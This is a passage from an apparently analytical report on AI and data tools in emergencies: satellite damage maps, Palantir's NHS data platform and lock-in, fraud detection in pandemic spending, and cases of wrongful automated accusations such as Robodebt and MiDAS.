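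A correction of this kind cannot settle an individual household's claim. An agency that relied on the example map would turn away 1,000 families whose homes were destroyed, and it could not detect a fraudulent claim for any of the 4,750 wrongly flagged buildings. People have already made similar mistakes when judging damage from images. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images in place of inspections, and mislabelled damage led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites a National Academies study of the case, which found that the agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

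### What the images miss

Satellite images mostly show roofs, so they can miss damage to the rest of a building. An earthquake can collapse a building's floors onto one another but leave the roof in one piece, and the building can then look almost unharmed from above. Voelker and colleagues found a building in Antakya that engineers on the ground had graded as very heavily damaged, but Microsoft's map gave it a damage score of 0%. The damage was on the building's sides. Floodwater can also ruin the inside of a house without marking its roof.

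Even the damage labels that models learn from vary with the type of image people grade. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini and colleagues had people grade damage to 15,814 buildings in satellite images taken after three American hurricanes, then compared their grades with existing ones from drone images. At least 29% of the grades differed, and the satellite grades showed less damage. The two sources gave similar totals for destroyed buildings, so most of the difference was in partial damage. The drone grades are probably more accurate because the images are much sharper, but the researchers had no ground inspections to confirm this.

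Cloud can hide damage from optical satellites, and it covered 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in Microsoft's images of Black River. Radar works through cloud. In Türkiye, radar satellites imaged the whole affected area within ten days, while the sharpest optical images covered only 5.4% of it. The radar maps in *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* had an F1 of 0.47, about twice that of the best optical map, and matched the ground data well when averaged over neighbourhoods. However, the researchers were testing their own maps. Voelker and colleagues also found that a NASA radar map with 30-metre pixels could not distinguish levels of damage in individual buildings.

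Damaged buildings are also an imperfect guide to where people need help. Microsoft combined its map with population data to estimate that 160,000 people were affected in the four Turkish cities. That approach counts people where they normally live, but the earthquakes displaced more than a million. Aid agencies need other sources, such as reports from shelters, to find out where those people have gone.

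### Whether responders used the maps

*Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of AI damage maps in use. Texas A&M University ran its drone system in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but the images took about a day to reach the researchers because of poor wireless connections. For one site, the field team reduced the resolution to send the images faster. The results looked so unreliable that the researchers withheld them, and when they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the damage grades changed. Emergency staff also had trouble opening the map files because the one mapping specialist available during Debby was soon overloaded, so the researchers began sending lists of street addresses as well.

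Responders did act on some of the results. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), which covers road maps from the same two hurricanes, reports that they immediately inspected places marked as damaged and largely ignored those marked as clear. They were therefore less concerned about false alarms than missed damage. This preference makes sense when a team can check each alarm quickly, but would be harder to sustain with thousands of false alarms across a city.

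Manzini and colleagues acknowledge in their account of the deployment that nobody measured whether the Florida maps led to faster or better decisions. They trained 91 emergency practitioners, who asked little about accuracy and mainly wanted to know whether the maps would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and 11 said they might.

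In Türkiye, a British-led team of engineers used Microsoft's map and several others to choose where to survey buildings. This is a documented case of maps influencing a decision, but the team arrived five weeks after the earthquakes to study the damage, not to rescue people. The American Red Cross, the World Food Programme and other agencies have also received Microsoft's maps, but Robinson and colleagues, who list these recipients, don't report what any of them did differently as a result.

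We lack evidence that satellite maps save lives, whether people or machine learning models produce them. *The Spatial and Temporal Influence of Cloud Cover on Satellite-Based Emergency Mapping* examined how cloud limits mapping after earthquakes, and states that its results do not causally link such mapping with fewer deaths. A better test would record where officials planned to send teams before seeing a map, where they sent them after seeing it, and what the teams found.

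## What happens when a private company runs the government's crisis data platform?

Officials managing a crisis need to combine records of free hospital beds, test results, vaccine stocks and the like, which different organisations hold in different formats. During COVID-19 the American and British governments turned to Palantir, an American software company, for data platforms that could do this within weeks. The platforms gave officials a better national picture, but its quality depended on the reports that hospitals sent in. England's National Health Service (NHS) later adopted Palantir's software for everyday care. In 2026 ministers had the option to stop using it, but decided there was too little time to replace it.

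### From hospital reports to decisions

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched HHS Protect in April 2020. Hospitals reported their occupied beds, COVID-19 patients and supplies each day, either through their state or through a portal run by another contractor, TeleTracking. HHS Protect combined these reports with test results and case counts. Federal officials used the combined data to see where hospitals were filling up and to divide scarce supplies of remdesivir, an antiviral drug.

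The hospital figures were unreliable at first. In July 2020, HHS told hospitals to stop reporting through the CDC's existing system and switch to a new one within days. Many struggled with the new forms and changing requirements, which left gaps and errors in the national totals. Reporting improved later, and at the end of 2022 HHS moved hospital data collection back to the CDC's system. Most of the errors arose before the data reached Palantir's software, so a different platform would probably have had them too.

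For vaccines, the US government used Tiberius, another system based on Palantir's software. Federal officials entered the number of doses they expected each week, and Tiberius divided them among the states by adult population. State officials chose which hospitals and pharmacies would receive their state's share, and the CDC's older ordering system passed the orders to the distributor. In December 2020 many states learned that their second shipment would be smaller than forecast. Tiberius had divided the doses correctly, but the total entered was too high. General Gustave Perna, who ran the distribution, apologised and explained that he had counted doses that were manufactured but not yet cleared for release.

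NHS England started its COVID-19 Data Store in March 2020. Hospitals supplied figures on beds, ventilators and staff absence, and other bodies added data on test results and calls to the NHS advice line. Palantir's Foundry software put all this into a common format, and officials used dashboards to see where demand was rising and where to send equipment. During the vaccination campaign, a similar platform broke down vaccinations by area, ethnicity, disability and deprivation. According to Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform*, this breakdown let local teams act quickly in communities with low uptake.

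Neither government tested its platform against an alternative, so nobody knows how many lives the software saved. But both kept their platforms after the emergency. In December 2022 the CDC signed a five-year contract worth up to $443 million that brought together HHS Protect, Tiberius and other systems. In Britain, Palantir charged £1 for its first months of work, and its pandemic contracts with the NHS came to £60 million, all without competition, according to *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract*. A government can reasonably skip a tender when it needs a system within days. But when it later holds one, the emergency supplier has an advantage because it already knows the data and officials are used to its product.

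### The Federated Data Platform

In November 2023, after an open tender, NHS England chose a consortium led by Palantir to provide the Federated Data Platform. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years, although the MP Martin Wrigley put its value at nearly £500 million in an April 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026). At £330 million, it would cost about £47 million a year, less than 0.2% of the £26 billion that the British public sector spends annually on digital technology, but the NHS depends on the platform because of what it does.

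The platform sits on top of hospitals' existing systems. As Powell (2026) explains in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, someone scheduling an operation may otherwise have to search several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free. The platform shows both together without copying everything into one central database. NHS trusts, which run hospitals, and integrated care boards, which plan care for an area, each have their own version, and NHS England runs a national one. The platform mainly joins records, but it also includes AI tools, as the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) confirmed in a parliamentary answer.

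The NHS already uses its data platform in public health emergencies. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director responsible for the platform, told MPs in June 2026 that the NHS used it to run vaccination programmes for COVID-19, flu, monkeypox, measles and meningitis B, and could set up such a programme within weeks (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A platform in daily use has an advantage over one that officials assemble during a crisis, because the data are already flowing and staff know how to use it.

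The evidence on everyday benefits is weaker. In April 2026 a minister said the platform could deliver up to £2.4 billion of benefits over time, which would be about £7 for every pound of the £330 million contract. That ratio leaves out what hospitals spend on using the platform, and Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, told the committee that this cost was not well established.

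Ministers also point out that the platform has helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. At the June hearing, Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said that nobody yet knew what would have happened without it. Hennessy explained that shorter waiting lists can mislead, because software can quickly remove people who have died or already been treated, but the remaining patients are not necessarily seen any sooner. For example, removing 1,500 such entries from a list of 10,000 would shorten it by 15% without any extra operations. In July 2026 the committee urged the government to drop the platform, noting in its letter that NHS England had acknowledged a lack of evidence for the claimed benefits, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*.

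Adoption has been rapid, with 117 of England's 134 acute hospital trusts using the platform by the end of March 2026, above the contract's target of 100. This is only partly a sign that hospitals preferred it, because NHS England's planning guidance had said that trusts "should" adopt it. Officials later clarified that trusts with better local tools could keep them.

### Who can see the records

NHS England's public description of the platform was wrong about who could see patients' data. Before records reach the national version, they pass through an area where some of them still identify patients. NHS England gave engineers, including Palantir's, administrator access to this area instead of requiring permission for each project, but its data protection assessment mentioned only NHS staff. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data, raised concerns.

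Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, apologised to MPs for the error but said it was in the wording, not the access itself. She and Bhayat said that engineers need a legitimate purpose, contractors' access must be renewed every three months, and a separate NHS England team audits it. These are useful safeguards, although NHS England is auditing itself. The government has since given more details of which engineers have access and updated its privacy notices, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

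Such errors matter in a crisis because a platform can only join data that people are willing to share. Jen Craft, an MP on the health committee, cited a press report that officials had warned the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make family doctors' records harder to include. Greater Manchester's own platform already includes those records, along with social care data, and Hennessy credits years of work to win public support. In a pandemic, family doctors' records would help officials find people at high risk before they reached hospital.

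### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in begins with how a platform defines the things it tracks. Before it can count free beds, someone has to define a bed, a patient and how the two relate. Palantir calls its set of definitions an ontology. The NHS has its own, the Canonical Data Model, which everyone connecting to the platform must use. According to a minister's written answer (Smyth 2025, *NHS*), the NHS has published this model so that other suppliers can study it. The NHS owns the data models and tools it pays for, but each company keeps the "background" intellectual property it brought to the contract.

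The data should therefore be fairly easy to move, but what people have built around them is harder to move. Suppose a hospital creates a tool that alerts a nurse when a patient's last test result arrives and the patient may be ready to go home. The hospital can take the test results and the idea to a new supplier, but if the alert relies on Palantir's software, someone has to rebuild and retest it. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault that comes with tools. Customers who change banks can take what they made, but must leave behind some of the tools they used to make it.

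The supplier also learns from running the platform. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford who chairs the Open Data Institute, told MPs that Palantir would have gained valuable knowledge of how hospitals work and what they need from their data. Wrigley said that the contract assigns "know-how" entirely to Palantir. The NHS has knowledge of its own. Tom Bartlett writes in his series *Inside FDP* that he led a 150-person NHS England team that built the platform. That knowledge helps only if enough of the team stays, and the NHS has been losing technical staff.

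The hospitals that gain most from the platform are also the most vulnerable to losing it, because a hospital that previously used spreadsheets has no comparable system to fall back on. Hennessy said that places with mature systems have often built them from several suppliers' components, so they can replace one part without losing the rest.

These costs can keep a buyer with a more expensive supplier. Suppose switching to a rival would cost the NHS £30 million but save it £10 million a year over a five-year contract. The NHS would gain £20 million by switching. But if hospitals first spend two years building tools that would cost another £25 million to replace, switching would cost £55 million and save only £50 million, so the NHS would be better off staying. This can happen even if each tool was worth building.

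NHS England says the contract limits this risk. Its *Contract explainer* lists exit planning, a seven-year limit, and technical standards that favour services it can move elsewhere. NHS England also tests every year whether it could recover from an outage, and it has the right to take control of the service in an extreme event. That right would help during a dispute, but running the service for long without Palantir would be much harder, because the NHS would still need the company's software and people who could maintain it.

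### Was it too late to leave?

The contract committed the NHS for three years from March 2024. It could then be extended once by two years and twice by one year. Politicians called the end of the first term a "break clause", although the contract would end then unless the government extended it. Officials had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if they planned to leave.

*Rewiring the state*, published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in June 2026, described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few suppliers. The committee's summary, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), called for replacing Palantir with an in-house system or a British provider. The committee also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year, as Computer Weekly reported in *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US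 cloud grip*. In October, the government agreed to develop a strategy against supplier lock-in but made no commitment on Palantir.

A government review then concluded that switching suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The conclusion is plausible, but it is weak evidence of lock-in, because a four-month switch was probably not feasible even with perfectly portable software. Bhayat told MPs that the original procurement had taken more than 15 months. At that pace, the NHS would have had to start looking by December 2025 to have a new supplier by March 2027, and would then have needed time to move. Newer procurement rules might have saved some of that time, but the government's practical chance to leave had passed about a year before the formal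 deadline.

The difficulty of switching suppliers is better evidence of lock-in. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said that replacing the supplier on a contract like this usually takes one to three years. He said the NHS would also have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up, which would delay further benefits. But this is a general estimate. Thompson also said that officials could work out the real risks only after choosing a replacement, so the review cannot have measured the disruption from any particular one.

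Hennessy did not think it was too late. He thought the answer depended on what the NHS wanted to buy. If it set common standards and let hospitals use different tools, it would not need to replace one all-in-one product with another. Shadbolt was more cautious, saying that British firms had the ability but that assembling a consortium would take time. Gill noted that the government had already left Palantir's system for Homes for Ukraine, a refugee housing programme. That shows that leaving is possible, though it would be much harder to leave a platform used across most of England's hospitals.

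On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced that Palantir's contract for the NHS data platform would be extended to March 2029 and then end, according to *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The NHS will begin a new tender in the second half of 2027, with more emphasis on open standards and British technology. Foreign firms will be able to bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

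The timetable is tight. Frith expects the procurement to take 18 months, so it would finish between January and June 2029. If that covers only choosing a supplier, the NHS will have at most about three months to move to a new platform before the contract ends, while Thompson puts the whole process at one to three years. The NHS may then need another extension, which the original terms would allow until March 2031. Good Law Project, a campaign group that opposed the contract, reports in *WIN* (2026) that the transition will begin in January 2027. That would help if the transition includes documenting and rebuilding local tools. The Doctors' Association UK and its allies want an exit plan now and want hospitals to stop expanding their use of the platform, according to the association's *Palantir* (2026). An early exit plan would have little downside. A freeze would make leaving easier, but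 hospitals with poor systems would have to wait years for tools that could help them now.

Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised more investment in Britain. Before the decision, Louis Mosley, a senior Palantir executive, had argued that removing the company would harm patient care, according to Salisbury CND's *MP rejects Palantir’s claims that criticism of NHS England deal*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Thompson made a similar point about the cost of a transition.

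Replacing Palantir would also leave other dependencies in place. In *Revealed*, Colbert (2026) calculates that the British government has spent or committed at least £992 million on Palantir contracts, including those for defence and policing. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, McCluggage (2026) argues that Microsoft's hold on government computing is the bigger concern. A British replacement that ran on an American company's cloud would reduce the government's dependence on Palantir but still leave it dependent on an American company.

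### What the Imperial evaluation can settle

NHS England has commissioned a team from Imperial College London to evaluate the platform independently. The team's final report is due in 2029, long after the decision to extend the contract and probably after the NHS has written the terms of the next tender. Earlier findings could inform that tender if the team publishes them in time.

The evaluation could show whether the platform improves care, for example by comparing hospitals that adopted it early with those that adopted it later. If operations rose by 6% at the early adopters and by 4% at the others over the same period, the platform might have caused the difference of two percentage points. This works only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Early adopters may have had keener managers, or worse systems and more room to improve. By March 2026 only 17 acute trusts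 were not yet using the platform, so few hospitals without it remain for comparison.

A good result would still not show that the NHS needs Palantir. Every hospital on the platform uses Palantir's software, so comparing them measures the value of joining records with that software, but cannot show whether another supplier's product might do as well. Greater Manchester's care board runs its own system, but its hospitals use some of the national platform's tools, so it offers only a partial comparison. Data on routine operations also cannot show how the platform would cope with a severe pandemic, when hospitals may be too short of staff to report promptly and officials may need information that nobody planned to collect.

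### Lock-in is not capture

Capture means that a supplier shapes the policies of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. It differs from lock-in, in which a department depends on a supplier it can't easily replace. Either can occur without the other, so they require different evidence.

Most of the public evidence for capture in this case concerns personal ties. At the June hearing the MP Ben Coleman, citing the *Financial Times*, said that the health department's most senior official had advised one of the consortium's firms at the time of the procurement. He also said that the chair of several London hospital trusts had proposed extending Palantir's work to family doctors' records even though, according to board papers, he was excluded from decisions about the company. Gill replied that, as she understood it, nobody named in the newspaper's reports had been involved in awarding the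 contract.

These ties justify scrutiny, but they don't show that Palantir changed a policy. Coleman offered no evidence that the company had prompted the proposal on family doctors' records. Another *Financial Times* report said officials had warned staff not to criticise the platform, but Bhayat denied this. If true, it would show managers protecting their programme, which they might do with any supplier. The decision to end the contract in 2029 also counts against strong capture, though less so if Palantir can bid again.

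Lock-in can give a supplier influence even without any improper contact. Ministers rely heavily on the people who run the platform to judge how disruptive replacing it would be, and those people depend on Palantir for some of what they know about it. Palantir's position would be strongest in an emergency. If a new pandemic began in 2028, the NHS would need the platform to organise vaccinations, and hardly any minister would risk replacing it at the same time.

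## Does AI reduce fraud in emergency spending or increase it?

During COVID-19, many governments paid out emergency money quickly with few checks, and lost very large sums to fraud. The best-documented defence is a simple check of applicants' details against other records, such as confirming that a Social Security number belongs to the person using it. Machine learning may catch more fraud, but there is little evidence of how much more. AI also helps fraudsters by making false identities and documents cheaper to produce, although most of the pandemic losses came before such tools were widely available.

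### Why emergency money is exposed

In an emergency, an agency must pay many people it has never dealt with, often through a new programme, and has less time to learn who they are than when it pays the same people every month. The United States created four new unemployment programmes just as demand reached a record, according to *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding*, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress. The states ran these programmes, and most could not check whether someone was using the same Social Security number to claim elsewhere.

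HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of Covid Counter-Fraud Commissioner Tom Hayhoe, describes several weaknesses in Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme. Officials launched the scheme within two weeks of the chancellor proposing it, and lenders made 1.5 million loans worth £46.5 billion. A business could borrow up to a quarter of its annual turnover, to a maximum of £50,000, and reported that turnover itself. Small companies didn't have to file profit and loss accounts, so lenders had little to check the figure against. The government guaranteed the whole loan, so lenders also had less reason to look for fraud. Each business was entitled to only one loan, but banks had no shared check for duplicates until June 2020, after they had lent about £29 billion. Hayhoe thinks an earlier check could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of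 fraud and error.

### How much governments lost

| Spending | Official estimate | Share of spending | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment benefits | $100–135 billion | 11–15% | Fraud |
| US disaster loans to businesses | Over $136 billion | 33% | Potential fraud |
| US Paycheck Protection loans | $64 billion | About 8% | Potential fraud |
| UK COVID-19 spending | £10.9 billion | About 3% | Fraud and error |

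All of these figures are uncertain. The estimate for unemployment benefits, from GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, extrapolates from a sample of payments. The Department of Labor replied that this method "likely overestimates" fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). States had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments, but that total leaves out any fraud they hadn't detected. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double to $100-135 Billion* cites outside experts who put the loss higher, at $400 billion.

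The two loan estimates come from the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), whose *Report 23-09* (2023) puts potential fraud at over $200 billion. Fortune (2023) breaks the total down by programme. The SBA objected that serious flaws in the work had greatly inflated the total, according to Axios' *Government watchdog estimates U.S. lost $200 billion to COVID fraud* (2023).

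The British total includes honest mistakes. For example, local authorities identified 10,065 irregular business grants and classed only 7% as fraud. But the UK Government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) acknowledges that the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which leads the government's work on fraud, thinks the true losses exceed £10.9 billion. One reason is that the checks on Bounce Back loans often could not detect borrowers who had exaggerated their turnover.

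### What record matching found

In 2020 Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general with a shared analytics centre. In *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (Dieffenbach, 2026), the committee's director describes one of its most useful tests. The committee drew a random sample from 67.5 million successful applications for pandemic loans and unemployment benefits. It asked the Social Security Administration whether each applicant's Social Security number was real, whether it matched the name and date of birth given, and whether the person was alive. The agency answered yes or no within days, without handing over its records.

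The committee estimated from the answers that the programmes had paid about $79 billion to applicants using 1.4 million potentially stolen or invalid numbers. That is roughly a quarter of the combined losses estimated by GAO and the SBA's inspector general. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as typing errors or name changes. The test also misses people who used their own identity and lied about their business. Even so, the test needed no machine learning, and the government could have run it before paying.

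The US Treasury has a similar service, Do Not Pay, which compares payments with lists such as death records. According to Treasury figures in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, one year of access to Social Security's full death list produced a net benefit of $109 million. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reports that the Treasury screened about $3.7 trillion of payments in fiscal year 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much fraud the service stopped.

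Britain's tax authority, HMRC, already held payroll and tax records for many claimants when it began paying wage support. Its automated checks blocked more than 65,000 claims before payment and prevented £430 million of fraud and error. HMRC still lost an estimated £5 billion of the £98 billion it paid out. For the government-guaranteed Bounce Back loans, most of the analysis took place after banks had paid out the money. Government auditors attribute £531 million of savings to that analysis, but part of this came from cancelling guarantees, which moved losses from taxpayers to banks.

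Simple matching can also catch honest borrowers. British officials wanted to stop borrowers from closing their companies to escape repayment, so they compared applications to dissolve a company with the list of COVID-19 loans and blocked every match. About 70,000 businesses then repaid or stayed open. Around 180,000 companies remained blocked when Hayhoe reported, including many that had failed honestly, because officials had too few investigators to distinguish them from the fraudulent ones.

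### Suspicious loans from online lenders

Researchers outside government found many suspicious loans by comparing public records. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, studied the $793 billion Paycheck Protection Program, which lent American businesses money to keep paying their staff. They looked for unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that contradicted the same firm's application to another programme.

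*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that about 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one of these signs. The share was 23% among online lenders. Suspicious loans were concentrated in certain online lenders, and their suspicious lending in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. Seven other measures pointed to the same lenders, so the result is less likely to come from one badly chosen indicator.

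Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program*, an industry reply, objects that a warning sign is not proof of fraud. It adds that online lenders reached many Black-owned businesses and new customers, while over 90% of large banks' loans went to existing clients. Banks had an easier job because they already knew most of their borrowers. But this does not explain why some online lenders did so much worse than others. Griffin also has an interest, since he runs a firm that investigates financial fraud, as he disclosed to Congress (Griffin 2022).

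In a second paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2024), Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan found that fraud spread over time between socially connected places, which often used the same online lenders. If people learn from friends how to commit the fraud, catching the first cases early can prevent many later ones.

### What network analysis and machine learning add

Because many fraudsters share bank accounts, addresses or helpers, investigators can look for links between applications. Each account, address or phone number becomes a point in a network, and a line joins any two that appear on the same form. Forty businesses with different owners may each look normal on their own but suspicious once investigators see that they all share one bank account.

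Analysts used this method to investigate Blueacorn, a company that processed Paycheck Protection loans. By tracing connections among borrowers, they expanded the investigation from 210 to 1,596 potential subjects, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The estimated loss rose from $13.6 million to $111.5 million, and the company's two founders each received a ten-year sentence. However, the analysis helped investigators after the money was gone, and tracing shared details through a database does not require machine learning.

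An anomaly score measures how unusual an application is. In its simplest form,

z = (claimed value − average value) / standard deviation.

If cafés report average pay of $40,000 per employee with a standard deviation of $10,000, one that reports $90,000 is five standard deviations above the average. It may be fraudulent, or it may have made a mistake or have one highly paid employee. Machine learning can combine hundreds of such details, including in ways that nobody thought to write a rule for. Other models learn from past fraud, but only from the cases that investigators happened to catch. They can recognise a familiar scheme quickly but may miss a new one.

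The committee's Fraud Prevention Engine uses both kinds of model and fixed rules, such as a flag for invalid Social Security numbers. Its developers trained it on about 5 million disaster loan applications, and it can assess 20,000 applications a second. Dieffenbach estimates that it would have flagged tens of billions of dollars for scrutiny if it had existed in March 2020. But he calls it a proof of concept, and his estimate doesn't separate the models' contribution from that of the rules. The Social Security check alone flags $79 billion, so the rules might account for most of the benefit.

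A fairer test would compare the rules alone with the whole engine on past applications that the models had not seen, counting how much more fraud the whole engine found and how many more honest applicants it flagged. Human review is more likely than the engine's speed to be the limit. At 20,000 applications a second, the engine could assess all 67.5 million in under an hour, but if it flagged 5% of them, people would have 3.4 million cases to review.

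Scores have been more clearly useful when cases are few and sums are large. The committee built a risk model for a pension rescue programme with just over 1,000 plans, and the reviews it prompted led to $261.9 million in recoveries, about half of the $500 million the committee has helped recover in total. Dieffenbach does not say whether this model used machine learning.

### Fraud that uses AI

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a child's Social Security number with a false name and date of birth. Generative AI can create a face, a voice and matching payslips for this identity, and fill in thousands of applications. It can also add flood damage to a photograph of an intact house. Officials who judge claims by whether the documents look genuine will therefore be easier to deceive.

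Checking a claim with the agency that holds the record is a better defence. The Social Security test would expose the child's number even if the photograph were convincing, and tax records can show that a payslip is forged. Neither check stops a fraudster who has stolen someone's complete and accurate details. Damage photographs are harder to verify because no agency holds a record of each house after a flood, and satellite maps are too unreliable to settle individual claims.

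There seems to be no official estimate of how much emergency money has been lost to AI-made identities, documents or photographs. The best-known loss to AI fraud was at a private company, where an employee in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* cites this case alongside forecasts from companies such as Experian, which sells fraud prevention. One article it cites pairs Experian's warning about AI with the $12.5 billion that consumers lost to fraud in a year, but that figure covers all types of fraud.

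Much of the recent testimony to Congress also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Burris (2026), who works for Socure, a company that sells identity checks, warned in *Written Testimony of Jordan Burris* that federal identity checks were designed for "a threat that no longer exists". He may be right, but his warning is about what criminals can do and doesn't measure how much they have taken. Maimon (2026), who works for SentiLink, another such company, describes in *Maimon Written Testimony* visiting mail-handling shops, virtual offices and shell companies linked to suspected fraud. Fraudsters still depend on such places, so investigators can find evidence there even when AI has made the paperwork.

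People also stole large sums during the pandemic without these tools. Blueacorn's founders and their partners fabricated payroll records, tax documents and bank statements to get government loans in 2020 and 2021. AI may mainly let more people do this at lower cost.

### When the system accuses honest people

Two of the worst failures in fraud detection involved ordinary benefits and fairly simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two seemed to disagree, it often assumed they had earned the annual income evenly across the year.

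Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, even though the records are accurate. The government then expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

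Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in 2013. When records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud, and the penalty for fraud was four times the disputed amount. A state review later found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud decisions made by the software alone were wrong. Where staff had been involved, 44% of about 22,600 decisions were wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may partly explain the errors in decisions involving staff, although staff may also have been applying bad rules.

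Machine learning could make such errors harder to challenge, because a claimant can dispute an averaged income more easily than a risk score built from hundreds of details. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine trained on millions of COVID* (2026) quotes GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, as warning that hasty use of AI against fraud has "already led to unintended outcomes". The committee plans to send the most serious flags from its engine to investigators, which is safer than letting software decide. Michigan's record suggests that reviewers also need time, access to the evidence and the authority to reject a flag.

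### How many honest people should wait?

Suppose a government receives one million claims of $1,000 each after a disaster, and 5% are fraudulent. Its checks stop 80% of the fraud but delay 3% of honest claims.

| | Claims | Stopped or delayed | Paid at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 950,000 | 28,500 | 921,500 |

The checks save $40 million and delay 28,500 honest claimants, or about $1,400 saved per person delayed. Ignoring the cost of running them, the checks are worthwhile if the average delay does less than $1,400 of harm. A delay of a few days probably does less harm than that, but a family that waits several weeks could lose its home. If 100 staff each review 20 claims a day, they will need about seven weeks to clear the 68,500 flagged claims, so the harm depends heavily on how many reviewers the government has.

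The same calculation can show whether a machine learning model is worth adding. If the model raises the share of fraud stopped from 80% to 85% but also raises the share of honest claims delayed from 3% to 4%, it saves another $2.5 million and delays another 9,500 people. It therefore saves only about $260 per extra delay, much less than the original checks do. A model that stopped no more fraud but delayed only 2% of honest claims would be more useful.

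If fraudsters used AI to submit three times as many false claims, the same checks would let through $30 million instead of $10 million. To hold losses at $10 million, the government would have to stop 93% of the false claims, and stricter checks would probably delay more honest people.

### Paying first and checking later

Governments have recovered little of what they lost by paying quickly, although they often defend fast payment on the grounds that they can recover the money afterwards. Britain has recovered 17% of its estimated losses (Institute for Government, 2026). By May 2023 American states had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1% of GAO's estimate. In the example, a government that made no checks would recover $8.5 million of its $50 million loss at Britain's rate, before paying investigators.

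Governments are better at recovering money from recipients they still deal with. For example, British departments deducted overpayments from later grants to bus operators. HMRC also received more than £1 billion in voluntary repayments of wage support, though some of this came from employers who had claimed honestly and found they didn't need it.

Splitting the payment is a compromise. If the government pays $250 at once and checks each claim before paying the other $750, it loses $20 million to fraudsters, $12.5 million in first payments and $7.5 million in second payments. That is twice the loss from checking every claim before paying anything, but every honest claimant gets some money immediately. Split payments suit aid for food and shelter better than business loans, because a small first payment may not keep a firm open.

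Some checks can improve accuracy with little delay, because a computer can look for a duplicate claim or an invalid number in seconds. But they require agencies to agree in advance to share data. Arts Council England had legal permission to compare its emergency grants with HMRC's wage support records, but it struggled to get the data in time and relied on asking recipients instead. Early British schemes lost a lot of money because of this lack of preparation. The first wave of business grants made up about half of the spending but 90% of the losses from fraud and error.

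Hayhoe found that British crisis planning, including a recent national exercise called Pegasus, still did not cover fraud control. In June 2026 the UK Government promised to include fraud control in future exercises and to review the law on sharing data in emergencies.

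## Does AI add to officials' capacity or erode their expertise?

In many government jobs, such as reviewing flagged claims, the number of trained staff limits how fast the work gets done. Office staff estimate that AI assistants save them perhaps 20 to 25 minutes a day, but this rarely makes an approval much faster because most of the delay is in other steps. Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI, though little of it comes from government. The best-documented losses of official expertise have come from outsourcing and staff cuts.

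### How much time AI assistants save

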